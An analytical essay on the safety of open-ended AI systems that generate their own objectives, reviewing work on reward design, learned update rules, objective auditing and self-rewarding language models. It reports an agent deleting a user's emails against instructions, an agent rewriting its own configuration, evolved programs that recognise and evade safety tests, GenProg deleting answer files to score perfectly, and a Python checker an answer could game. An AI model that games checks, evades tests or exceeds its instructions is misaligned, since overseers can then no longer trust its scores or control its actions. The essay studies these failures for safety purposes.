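Another premise is that the inspector's errors concern things that matter for safety. Even if she can't predict the product's scent or the shape of its bottle, she may still be able to predict whether it is toxic.

Learnability also helps the inspector more than Sheth and colleagues' phrase "intrinsically unpredictable" suggests. In the example, her prediction one day ahead is always off by 1 point, no matter how long the system has been running. She can't approve the whole series on day 10, but she may be able to check each product just before its release. This supports Sheth and colleagues' recommendation of continuous evaluation more than it supports the idea that people must lose control.

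They also cite a real incident involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that works through a user's accounts. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but the software that compresses its working memory dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. This was a serious failure of control, but it happened because an instruction was lost during an ordinary task, so it is evidence about long-running agents whether or not they produce anything new.

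### Is the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety real?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They present this trade-off as a triangle and say it follows from the core properties of open-ended exploration, but they do not derive it from their definitions.

Their main example is OpenClaw's growth. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures show that a system can grow quickly while still insecure. Showing a trade-off would require comparing registries that grew at different speeds, or finding that fixing the vulnerabilities made the skills less novel. The word "necessarily" is also too strong, since a badly built system could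 improve on all three counts at once.

A weaker version of the argument is plausible. When people can review only a fixed number of products, speed and novelty compete with safety. Suppose they can review 20 a day and the system makes 100. They can slow the system down, restrict it to familiar designs that are quicker to review, or release 80 products a day unchecked. Better tools or more reviewers would ease this trade-off, so it depends on resources as well as on open-endedness.

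### The objections Sheth and colleagues answer

Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperation by themselves, which would make outside control less important. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less constrained setting, and that groups can also amplify failures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who run evolution on computers, supports their caution. In one study, under conditions that researchers expected to favour altruism, small robots with blue lights evolved to signal where food was. In other cases, once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up next to poison. Whether the robots cooperated depended partly on the conditions people had set.

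Another view is that open-ended search makes AI safer by finding weaknesses, as Rainbow Teaming does. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but point out that such search can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Their point is fair, though they don't show which effect is larger.

Sceptics also argue that safety measures may not work on such systems, or may hold back valuable research. Sheth and colleagues answer that they do not want to constrain development broadly. This is hard to reconcile with their opening position that people must address the risks "before further development". In their title, they ask only that safety come before deployment, and the paper's arguments support that narrower demand better.

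### Fixed objectives go wrong too

The most damaging objection is that people also lose control of systems with fixed, hand-written objectives, and none of those replies addresses it. Sheth and colleagues say that a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what a system will do, because high-scoring behaviour is more likely than low-scoring behaviour. But people can expect a system to score well and still not know how it will do so.

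In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Another researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that did not move at all. He switched to measuring how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and got tall poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air. Some of these poles scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

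GenProg is a program that uses evolution to repair faulty software. Researchers scored its candidate repairs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and every other candidate then received perfect scores.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. But they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

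The story most relevant to certification comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs. To stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster, he paused the system at every mutation, tested the mutant in a separate environment, and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying speeds began to rise because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs. When he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

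In one real case, a safety test based on a human-written rule lost its validity over time because the programs kept changing and those that evaded the test left more descendants. Selection for passing a test without having the property it checks is a much better reason than novelty to expect safety certificates to fail. It also applies to systems that nobody would call open-ended.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical version of the objection. They study a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent achieves them. Under their assumptions, performance can stay above a safety threshold only if

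> bits of information about the designer's preferences ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a statistical distance that grows as the safety threshold rises above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If D is 4 bits and a is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes because most would be unattainable.

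The paper's main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, an assumption the paper relaxes only partly. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so the theorem may greatly overstate how much a designer would need to specify. One remedy the paper discusses is to keep updating the objective as people respond to what the agent does. If that remedy works, a changing objective could be safer than a fixed one, provided that people's feedback determines the changes.

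### What generated objectives add

The researchers in these stories mostly got what they wanted in the end by noticing something odd, changing the objective and running the experiment again. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, observes that researchers usually do this debugging in simulations, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. Debugging is harder in several ways when the system generates its own objectives.

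One reason is that the objective can keep changing. When Krcah changed his scoring rule, the new rule stayed in place until he changed it again. A system that writes its own scoring rules could replace a corrected rule with one that produces the towers again. People would then have to correct whatever generates the rules, or the outer objective that selects them, which is less direct.

The danger is greater if the system controls part of how it learns. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers let evolution set its own mutation rate. They expected better results, but the rate evolved to zero. Most mutations are harmful in the short run, so lineages that stopped mutating did well for a while but could no longer adapt. The problem goes away when selection does not force short-term improvement, so people could still fix it by changing the selection rule.

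Generated objectives can also make failures harder to reproduce. To find out what caused a failure, researchers like to repeat a run with one thing changed. Sheth and colleagues argue that this is difficult in open-ended systems because nobody can easily recreate all the intermediate feedback and internal states, and because small changes can have large effects later. In a simulation, researchers can address much of this by saving every generated objective and the random numbers used to produce it, but they can't rerun months of contact with real users.

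Later objectives can inherit errors from earlier ones. Suppose an AI grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, and the next grader learns to accept those same answers. If each new grader also accepts 2% of the bad answers that the previous one would have caught, the tenth grader accepts about 18% of all bad answers. A fixed grader would stay at 2%, although a model training against it might learn to produce exactly the bad answers that it misses. People could detect the growing error by marking fresh answers themselves and testing every grader on them, but not by asking each grader to check the next.

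The Hyperagents instruction to skip certificate checks spread to later versions in this way. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks, even though anyone could have read the instructions in the file.

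## Whether people can audit a learned objective

Anyone could have read the OpenClaw agent's new instructions, but other generated objectives are much harder to inspect. An objective in the form of a neural network has no text to read. An objective written as computer code has named terms and comments that make it easier to inspect, but these help less than they seem to, because a person can understand every line and still not foresee what a system trained on it will do.

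### A learning rule in the form of a network

DiscoRL is a rule from Google DeepMind for training reinforcement-learning agents. Its developers found it through an automated search instead of writing it themselves (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*).

In a conventional algorithm, the agent has a policy for choosing actions and also makes predictions that help it learn. A typical prediction is the total score the agent can expect after a certain action. This output means "expected score" only because the programmer chose that meaning and wrote a loss that grows as the output moves away from the score the agent actually gets.

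DiscoRL's agents have additional outputs that nobody assigned a meaning to. A second network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to compute targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent learns by moving its outputs towards these targets, so the targets determine what the additional outputs come to represent.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. The search improves it by repeating four steps.

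1. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the targets of one shared meta-network.
2. The search estimates how well the updated agents perform, using the reward that each environment already provides.
3. It calculates how a small change to each weight in the meta-network would have affected that performance. This calculation gives the "meta-gradient".
4. It changes the weights in the direction that would have helped, and the agents carry on learning under the revised rule.

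The search raises a weight if a slightly higher value would have led to better scores, even if nobody knows why the change helps.

Before DiscoRL, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described a whole update rule that was learned, including what the agent should predict. The rule had developed a form of bootstrapping, in which an agent corrects an earlier prediction using a later one instead of waiting for the final outcome. Human researchers had invented bootstrapping decades before, so a learned rule can contain ideas that experts recognise. The rule was learned in toy environments and achieved what the paper calls non-trivial performance on Atari games.

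DiscoRL does much better. The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third-party summary, it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. (An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.)

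Oh and colleagues also used Disco57 to train agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that had not been used to discover it. They then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games used in neither search. They report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks, and that the rule improved as they added more varied environments.

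### What people know about DiscoRL's rule

In DiscoRL, people chose the environments. The reward in each environment stayed fixed and remained the measure of the agents' performance. In the two-level formula, people controlled F and the search produced g. DiscoRL changes how an agent learns to get a high score in a game, but not what counts as a high score.

Oh and colleagues also have some idea of what the unlabelled outputs came to represent. They found that the outputs carry information about large upcoming rewards and about the policy's future entropy, which is how undecided the agent will be between its possible actions. Both concern events a moderate time ahead.

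This finding is useful, but an auditor would also want to know how the meta-network uses the output that tracks future indecision. High expected indecision might lead to targets that make the agent explore more or settle on one action sooner, and the effect could differ between situations.

It is also hard to predict what the rule will do in an environment unlike the ones in the search. Suppose that in every game used for discovery, taking a large reward early never led to trouble later. The rule could then have come to favour quick gains and still have excellent benchmark scores. A conventional algorithm normally includes a discount factor, a number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, which a reviewer can find and question. In DiscoRL, a similar preference could be spread over thousands of weights.

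A search for learning rules can produce a program instead of a network. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a short summary of that work, reports that the resulting algorithms beat leading methods through "non-intuitive mechanisms". People can read these algorithms, but evidently would not have expected them to work.

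Anyone who wants to require readable rules needs to know how much they would reduce performance. Researchers had little evidence on this until recently. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of earlier comparisons.

### Eureka and rewards written as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) produces its objectives as code that any programmer can read. It uses GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a one-line description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, but no existing reward function, and wrote 16 candidates.

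Eureka trained a robot with each reward that ran without errors and measured the result with the benchmark's fixed task score. For 20 tasks with a pair of robotic hands, this score was whether the robot succeeded. Eureka then gave GPT-4 the best candidate and a written report on its training, and asked for 16 improved versions. Each run had five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so the search could test up to 400 candidates for one task.

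A single score doesn't show what went wrong, so the written report lists the value of each reward term at several points during training. A term that hardly changes, for example, suggests that the robot isn't learning from it, so GPT-4 can rewrite that term. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task scores, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The Eureka paper compared the system's rewards with ones written by the benchmarks' own designers. It reports that Eureka did better on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include some ties, because the detailed results describe Eureka as matching or beating the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. The comparison was otherwise fairly strict, since the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. But it used the same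 task score that Eureka had tried to maximize in its search, and human designers may have cared about other things, such as whether the robot moved naturally.

An auditor cannot reliably predict how well a generated reward will perform from how closely it resembles one an expert would write. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, meaning that behaviour that scored higher on one reward tended to score lower on the other, but the robots trained on Eureka's version did significantly better on the task. An auditor who rejected unfamiliar rewards would therefore have rejected some of the best ones.

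### Three readable terms and a robot that fell over

A later project shows how a readable reward can still mislead its readers. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, wanted to train a four-legged robot in simulation and then run it on a real floor. The goal was to run forward at 2 metres per second. Without any instructions about safety, the original Eureka method produced this reward:

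> exp(−(v − 2)² ÷ 2) − 0.25 × change in commands − 0.25 × body rotation

Here v is the robot's forward speed in metres per second. Each term is easy to explain:

- The speed term is highest, at 1, when the robot runs at exactly 2 metres per second, and falls as it runs faster or slower.
- The term for changes in commands penalises jerky control of the joints.
- The rotation term penalises a body that rolls, pitches or turns.

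Most reviewers would probably approve this objective because it rewards the right speed and penalises jerking and wobbling, which seems to describe a good runner.

The robot trained on it reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation by dragging three of its feet and its hip along the ground. On the real floor, it fell face-first at the starting line.

The calculation below shows how this gait could win. The two running speeds come from DrEureka's simulations, where a robot trained with safety instructions ran at 1.70. The figures for commands and rotation are invented.

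| Behaviour | Speed | Change in commands | Body rotation | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Upright running | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.956 − 0.075 − 0.100 = 0.781 |
| Dragging the hip | 1.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.986 − 0.050 − 0.050 = 0.886 |

With these numbers, dragging scores best on every term. It is faster in the simulator, and resting a hip on the ground may also keep the body steady. No term depends on which parts of the robot touch the floor, so nothing in the reward offsets these gains.

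A reader can check that the reward omits posture only if they think of posture. To predict that dragging a hip would score well, they also need facts about the simulator that aren't in the reward, such as how much dragging slows the robot down. With more realistic friction, the same three terms might have produced a robot that runs well.

The fixed task score, which for this task was exp(−(v − 2)² ÷ 0.25) added up over the run, didn't help either. At a steady speed, the dragging robot would get about 0.89 per step and the upright one about 0.70. The search therefore correctly ranked dragging higher by this score, and more rounds would not have fixed the problem.

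Code can also mislead at the level of a single line. To illustrate how Eureka edits its rewards, Ma and colleagues print one for turning an object in a robotic hand. It has three weighted terms:

> 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × angular velocity penalty

Above the speed limit, the last term's penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, although its name suggests that it should grow. The code defines the penalty as zero up to a speed of 0.5 and as exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it. The robot loses about 0.12 points per step when the object spins at 0.6 and almost nothing when it spins at 2.5, so a robot that has already passed the limit has an incentive to spin the object faster. The paper does not mention this. A reader who trusted the name would get the direction of the penalty wrong, even though the calculation takes only a minute.

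People have similar trouble with rewards they write themselves. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. If people can't reliably predict the effects of their own rewards, they are unlikely to do better when reviewing someone else's.

### What DrEureka's safety instruction changed

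DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description. For the running robot, Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real machine and should be steady. They also asked for the torso to stay level and about 0.34 metres above the ground, and for the legs to move smoothly without reaching their joint limits.

GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies separate terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. In the earlier reward, a robot could make up for a penalty by gaining more on another term. When the terms are multiplied, one low term lowers the whole reward. For example, if a dragging robot's torso were at a hypothetical 0.20 metres, the height term would be exp(−5 × 0.14), or about 0.50, which would halve the reward. Counting only speed and height, the dragging robot would get 0.42 and the upright one 0.74.

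| Reward | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

With the instruction, the robot ran slightly slower in simulation, but in reality it ran instead of falling over. This is good evidence that plain-language requirements can shape a generated objective. However, people had to supply the requirements that mattered. They knew how high the robot's torso should be and put the number in the prompt, and GPT-4 turned it into code. A designer who had not thought of posture could only have added a general request for safety, and the experiment did not test whether that would be enough.

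The table leaves out DrEureka's other component, in which GPT-4 chose ranges for physical properties such as friction and mass. The simulator varied these properties during training so that the robot would cope with differences between the simulation and the real world. With this addition, the 16 policies averaged 1.66 metres per second on the real floor and the best reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a configuration designed by people.

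GPT-4 had to explain in writing why it chose each range, and the explanations in the paper are sensible. For instance, it chose a low range for bounciness because the task was running. But DrEureka normally gives GPT-4 limits within which an initial policy still works. When Ma and colleagues withheld those limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-out. GPT-4 was still told to explain every choice, so a plausible explanation from the model that wrote an objective is weak evidence that the objective is sound.

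Simulation also could not identify the best of the 16 policies, because each had trained under different conditions, so Ma and colleagues tested them all on the real robot. Eureka had already needed human judgement because, as its designers acknowledge, a fixed task score may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. The new gait was a bit slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

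Both systems used GPT-4. Current models write much better code and would probably make fewer mistakes like the reversed penalty. But they would still be working towards the task score they were given, and in DrEureka that score favoured the robot on its hip.

### Recovering an objective from a trained model

The rewards used to train language models often come from preference models, which are closer to DiscoRL than to Eureka. Even the people who trained a preference model may not know which features of an answer raise its score, so some researchers try to infer the objective from the trained model and describe it in words.

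*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method called Obj-Disco. It needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It outputs a short list of objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity", each with a weight.

The method builds this list one objective at a time. If the reward model gives an answer 0.8 and the objectives found so far predict 0.5, the remaining 0.3 is unexplained. Obj-Disco draws 100 prompts at random, picks the 25 with the most unexplained reward, and shows another language model how the answers to them changed during training. That model suggests possible trends, such as answers becoming more detailed. Obj-Disco then selects the suggestion that explains the most remaining reward.

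The selected objective has to pass two checks before it joins the list. Other language models, given only its description, must score answers roughly as the method did. Its average score must also change fairly smoothly during training. The process then repeats with whatever remains unexplained.

To test the list of recovered objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on them and scored its answers with the original reward. For example, if the original model averages 0.80 and the new one averages 0.74, the new model has achieved 92.5% of the original's reward. Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90% on this measure across several tasks and reward models.

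This shows that the list captures most of what the reward model favours on typical prompts, but safety problems often arise on unusual ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model favours dangerous advice on 1% of prompts. Leaving this off the list would lower the average reward by at most 0.01, so in the example above the list could still score nearly 99%.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a known kind of problem. They took an open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness and used it to train a language model on conversations that included requests for harmful content. In one run, Obj-Disco returned three objectives: clearer, more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The researchers inspected the final model's answers to confirm that the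 unwanted behaviour was real.

The method reported a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs (95% confidence interval 42.3% to 75.4%). Asking a language model to list the objectives in one go never found one. The closest competing method, which selected from a prepared list of 15 objectives, found one in 44.1% of runs.

Repeating the analysis should help. If each run has a 58.8% chance of finding this fault, the chance that at least one of three runs finds it is about 93%. A single clean run is much weaker evidence that the fault is absent, since about four in ten runs would miss it. These detection rates come from one reward model with a fairly obvious fault, and could be much lower for a subtler one.

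Checkpoints saved partway through training seem to help the audit. In a small comparison, the full Obj-Disco method found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, while a version that used only the first and last models found it in one of four. Outsiders who test a finished product usually have neither the checkpoints nor the reward signal, so this kind of audit depends on the developer's cooperation.

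Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the results. They showed participants a few examples of how answers had changed during training and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. Participants were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% of the time with randomly chosen examples, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Obj-Disco's examples helped, but participants still got most answers wrong with only four options to choose from.

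Obj-Disco's checks create a deeper limitation. The method discards any objective that language models can't score consistently from a description, or whose trend is too irregular. This is a reasonable way to remove bad guesses, but it also means the final list will be readable even if the reward model favours something that has no convenient name in English. A tendency that appeared suddenly late in training could also fail the test for a smooth trend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the method's cost and possible biases in the language models it uses as judges.

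Chen and colleagues describe several other approaches. One group gave a model a hidden objective, and separate teams then tried to discover it by prompting the model and examining its internals. Others have compared a model's internal activity before and after training, or searched a reward model's entire vocabulary for the words it scores highest and lowest. None of these would transfer easily to DiscoRL, because its meta-network affects behaviour only through many rounds of learning, whereas a reward model gives each answer a score that an auditor can try to explain.

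### What text, behaviour and origin can establish

A person can read an objective to find out which variables it depends on. Anyone who reads the three-term running reward can be certain that it doesn't directly depend on the height of the robot's body. Eureka's prompts forbid GPT-4 to introduce new input variables, and a reviewer or a simple program can check whether the code complies.

A limited version of this check works for DiscoRL too, because people know the meta-network's inputs even if they can't interpret its weights. The meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards but not the screen image, so its output can't depend directly on a particular object in a game. It might still depend on one indirectly, since the agent's predictions are based on the image.

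People cannot tell what training will produce by reading the reward alone, because the result also depends on the environment and the learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently when only the algorithm's settings change.

Testing behaviour avoids this problem, and it works equally well whether the objective is code or a network. A test on a real floor immediately revealed what neither the reward nor the simulated score had captured. But a test shows only what one trained system did under the test's conditions, and Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when those conditions were recognisable. A learned update rule is harder still to test because it has no behaviour that people can observe directly. They can only test agents trained with it, and good behaviour by an agent trained in one environment is limited evidence about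 an agent trained in another.

Records of how an objective was produced show which pressures shaped it. DiscoRL's weights are unreadable, but its search is well documented. Oh and colleagues made the whole search deterministic, saved its intermediate states, and published the code and the weights of Disco103. Someone with enough computing power could repeat the search without one group of games and see whether a suspicious tendency disappears. Eureka's users can save every prompt, candidate and score, but they can't trace why GPT-4 wrote a particular line, because its training is not public.

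A record of an objective's origin can help reviewers find its faults, though it can't show that the objective is good. For the running robot, the record would show that the search had selected only for speed in simulation, and the code would confirm that no term covered posture. A reviewer who knew this would have good reason to watch the simulated robot run, and would have seen its hip on the ground before anyone tested the real one.

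## Language models that set and grade their own tasks

A language model can write its own exercises and mark its own answers, both of which people used to do. The two jobs go wrong in different ways. Suppose a model sets itself the problem 17 × 24. If the problem is too easy to teach it anything, training on it only wastes some computing power. But if the model marks the wrong answer 398 as correct, training makes it more likely to give that answer again.

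Badly chosen tasks can also do harm, because a model gets better at whatever it practises. But if the grading is reliable, the model won't be rewarded for false answers, even on a bad task.

### Self-set puzzles with an outside checker

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a language model on programming puzzles that it writes itself. The model writes puzzles as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Each role has its own reward, and both rewards update the same network.

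Every puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. There are three types of task:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Here [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
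- **Induction.** The solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The checker also tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the answer key. Python also rejects programs that crash, give different results on two runs, or use forbidden modules, such as the ones for random numbers. The answer key is correct even if the model would predict the wrong output for its own program.

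The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

> reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − success rate

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

Like POET's limits on how well a walker may score on a new course, this rule is meant to exclude tasks that are too easy or too hard. Zhao and colleagues say it rewards moderate difficulty most. But the formula as written gives the highest reward for puzzles that the solver almost never gets right, since a success rate of 1% would earn 0.99.

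The reward favours easier puzzles than its formula suggests because the system estimates the success rate from only eight attempts. A puzzle that the solver gets right 1% of the time will usually produce eight failures and earn nothing. If p is the true chance of success, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 0.06. The number of attempts may look like a choice about how much computing to use, but it also helps determine how hard the model's training puzzles are.

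The formula also measures difficulty rather than usefulness, and one way to make a program hard to follow is to write it badly. Zhao and colleagues found some sign of this. The proposer's programs scored slightly higher on average than the solver's programs for the same job on a standard measure of how hard code is to follow, and they observe that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted.

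### What the puzzles achieved

The main experiments used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding version on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programming puzzles. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 examples selected by people, averaged 48.6 overall.

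The "zero" in the title refers to the reinforcement learning. The models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code, and the method seems to depend on this earlier training. Larger Qwen models gained more than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, while a method that used human-selected problems raised its score to 20.5.

Training the proposer added only a small part of the improvement. With the general-purpose 7B model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new puzzles, the average still reached 45.4, so about four fifths of the gain came without any reward for writing good puzzles. At this scale, people could keep the task-writing instructions fixed and lose little performance, though a stronger proposer might make more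 difference.

The checker is also not fully separate from the model, because the checking code printed in the paper inserts the solver's answer into a line of Python and evaluates it. In principle, a solver could reply with an object programmed to equal anything, and Python would report a match. The Qwen models probably did not mainly learn tricks like this, since they also improved on outside benchmarks. But the flaw in the checker is the same kind of weakness that let GenProg get perfect scores by deleting the answer files, and a more capable solver would be more likely to find it.

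### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version generated reasoning that called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, whose stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several such outputs from the Llama model and conclude that systems of this kind still need oversight.

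The text is less alarming in context. Llama was writing a puzzle, and its instructions were to make one that would serve as an IQ test for a "test subject", with difficulty among the criteria. "Outsmarting" whoever reads the puzzle is therefore close to what it was told to do.

A single output like this can't show that the model has a lasting aim of outsmarting people, or that self-play gave it one. To test the effect of self-play, researchers could give the same prompts to the original Llama and to copies from later in training, then count how often each produces such text. Testing whether the text reflects a lasting aim would also require looking for related behaviour when the model is not writing puzzles.

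The output does show a limit of the checker. Python tests whether a puzzle is valid and whether an answer is right, and the reward also covers formatting. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, so training would neither discourage such text nor alert anyone to it. The researchers found it by reading the outputs.

### Models that judge their own answers

Most tasks people give language models can't be checked by a program such as a Python checker. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed that the model judge its own responses. They argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen reward model can't improve alongside the model it trains.

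A self-rewarding language model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely than the lower-scoring ones, and the new model repeats the process. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes an example of the scoring instructions. An answer can earn up to five points, the first for relevant information, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way.

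Yuan and colleagues put Llama 2 70B through three rounds of training in which it set and graded its own tasks. The resulting model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where a language model judges the answers. They also report that the model became a better judge. These results were encouraging in early 2024, but the leaderboard's judge may favor some of the same qualities as the AI judge used in training.

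*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. This is unsurprising, because a fluent but mistaken proof can still be relevant, address the whole question and look useful.

The model's answers can also improve faster than its judging. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, a judge that stops improving no longer gives useful feedback and causes reward hacking. A follow-up method called Meta-Rewarding therefore adds a third role, in which the model assesses its own judgements and learns to judge better. It also corrects for the tendency of AI judges to prefer long answers. But one model fills all three roles, so a mistaken belief that affects all of them would go uncorrected.

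### Majority vote as an answer key

In mathematics, a model can grade itself without writing any judgements, by answering the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. This works surprisingly well because correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use agreement with a model's own majority answer as the reward for reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers 16 questions 32 times each. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority for its question and 0 if it doesn't, and is never checked against a known correct answer.

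Researchers trained a model on each of three collections of problems and tested it on three separate competition sets. With each collection, the model's peak score was about twice its score before training. With two of the collections, it roughly matched the best results of a model trained on the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. On it, self-training reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training with true answers. Test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

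Reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that, on one question, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. In a vote of 32 answers, the wrong one would win about 70% of the time. Each win makes the model more likely to give that answer again, so unless the right answer happens to win enough early votes, the model ends up giving the wrong one almost every time. The table assumes that the wrong answer wins every vote and that each round doubles its weight relative to the others.

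| Training rounds | Wrong answer (earns the reward) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | under 0.1% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training with a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. If it is wrong, the average reward approaches 1 while accuracy approaches 0.

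### Why accuracy rises first

The same mechanism explains the early success. For example, a model might face 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. On the other 30, these probabilities are reversed. Before training, the model is right 47% of the time. Once training has made it always give the answer that was initially most likely, it gets all of the 70 right and none of the 30, so its accuracy rises to 70%.

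That is an improvement for anyone who asks the model a question once, but a person could have got the same 70% from the untrained model by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer. Similarly, when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on unlabelled test questions, its majority vote was only modestly better than the original model's.

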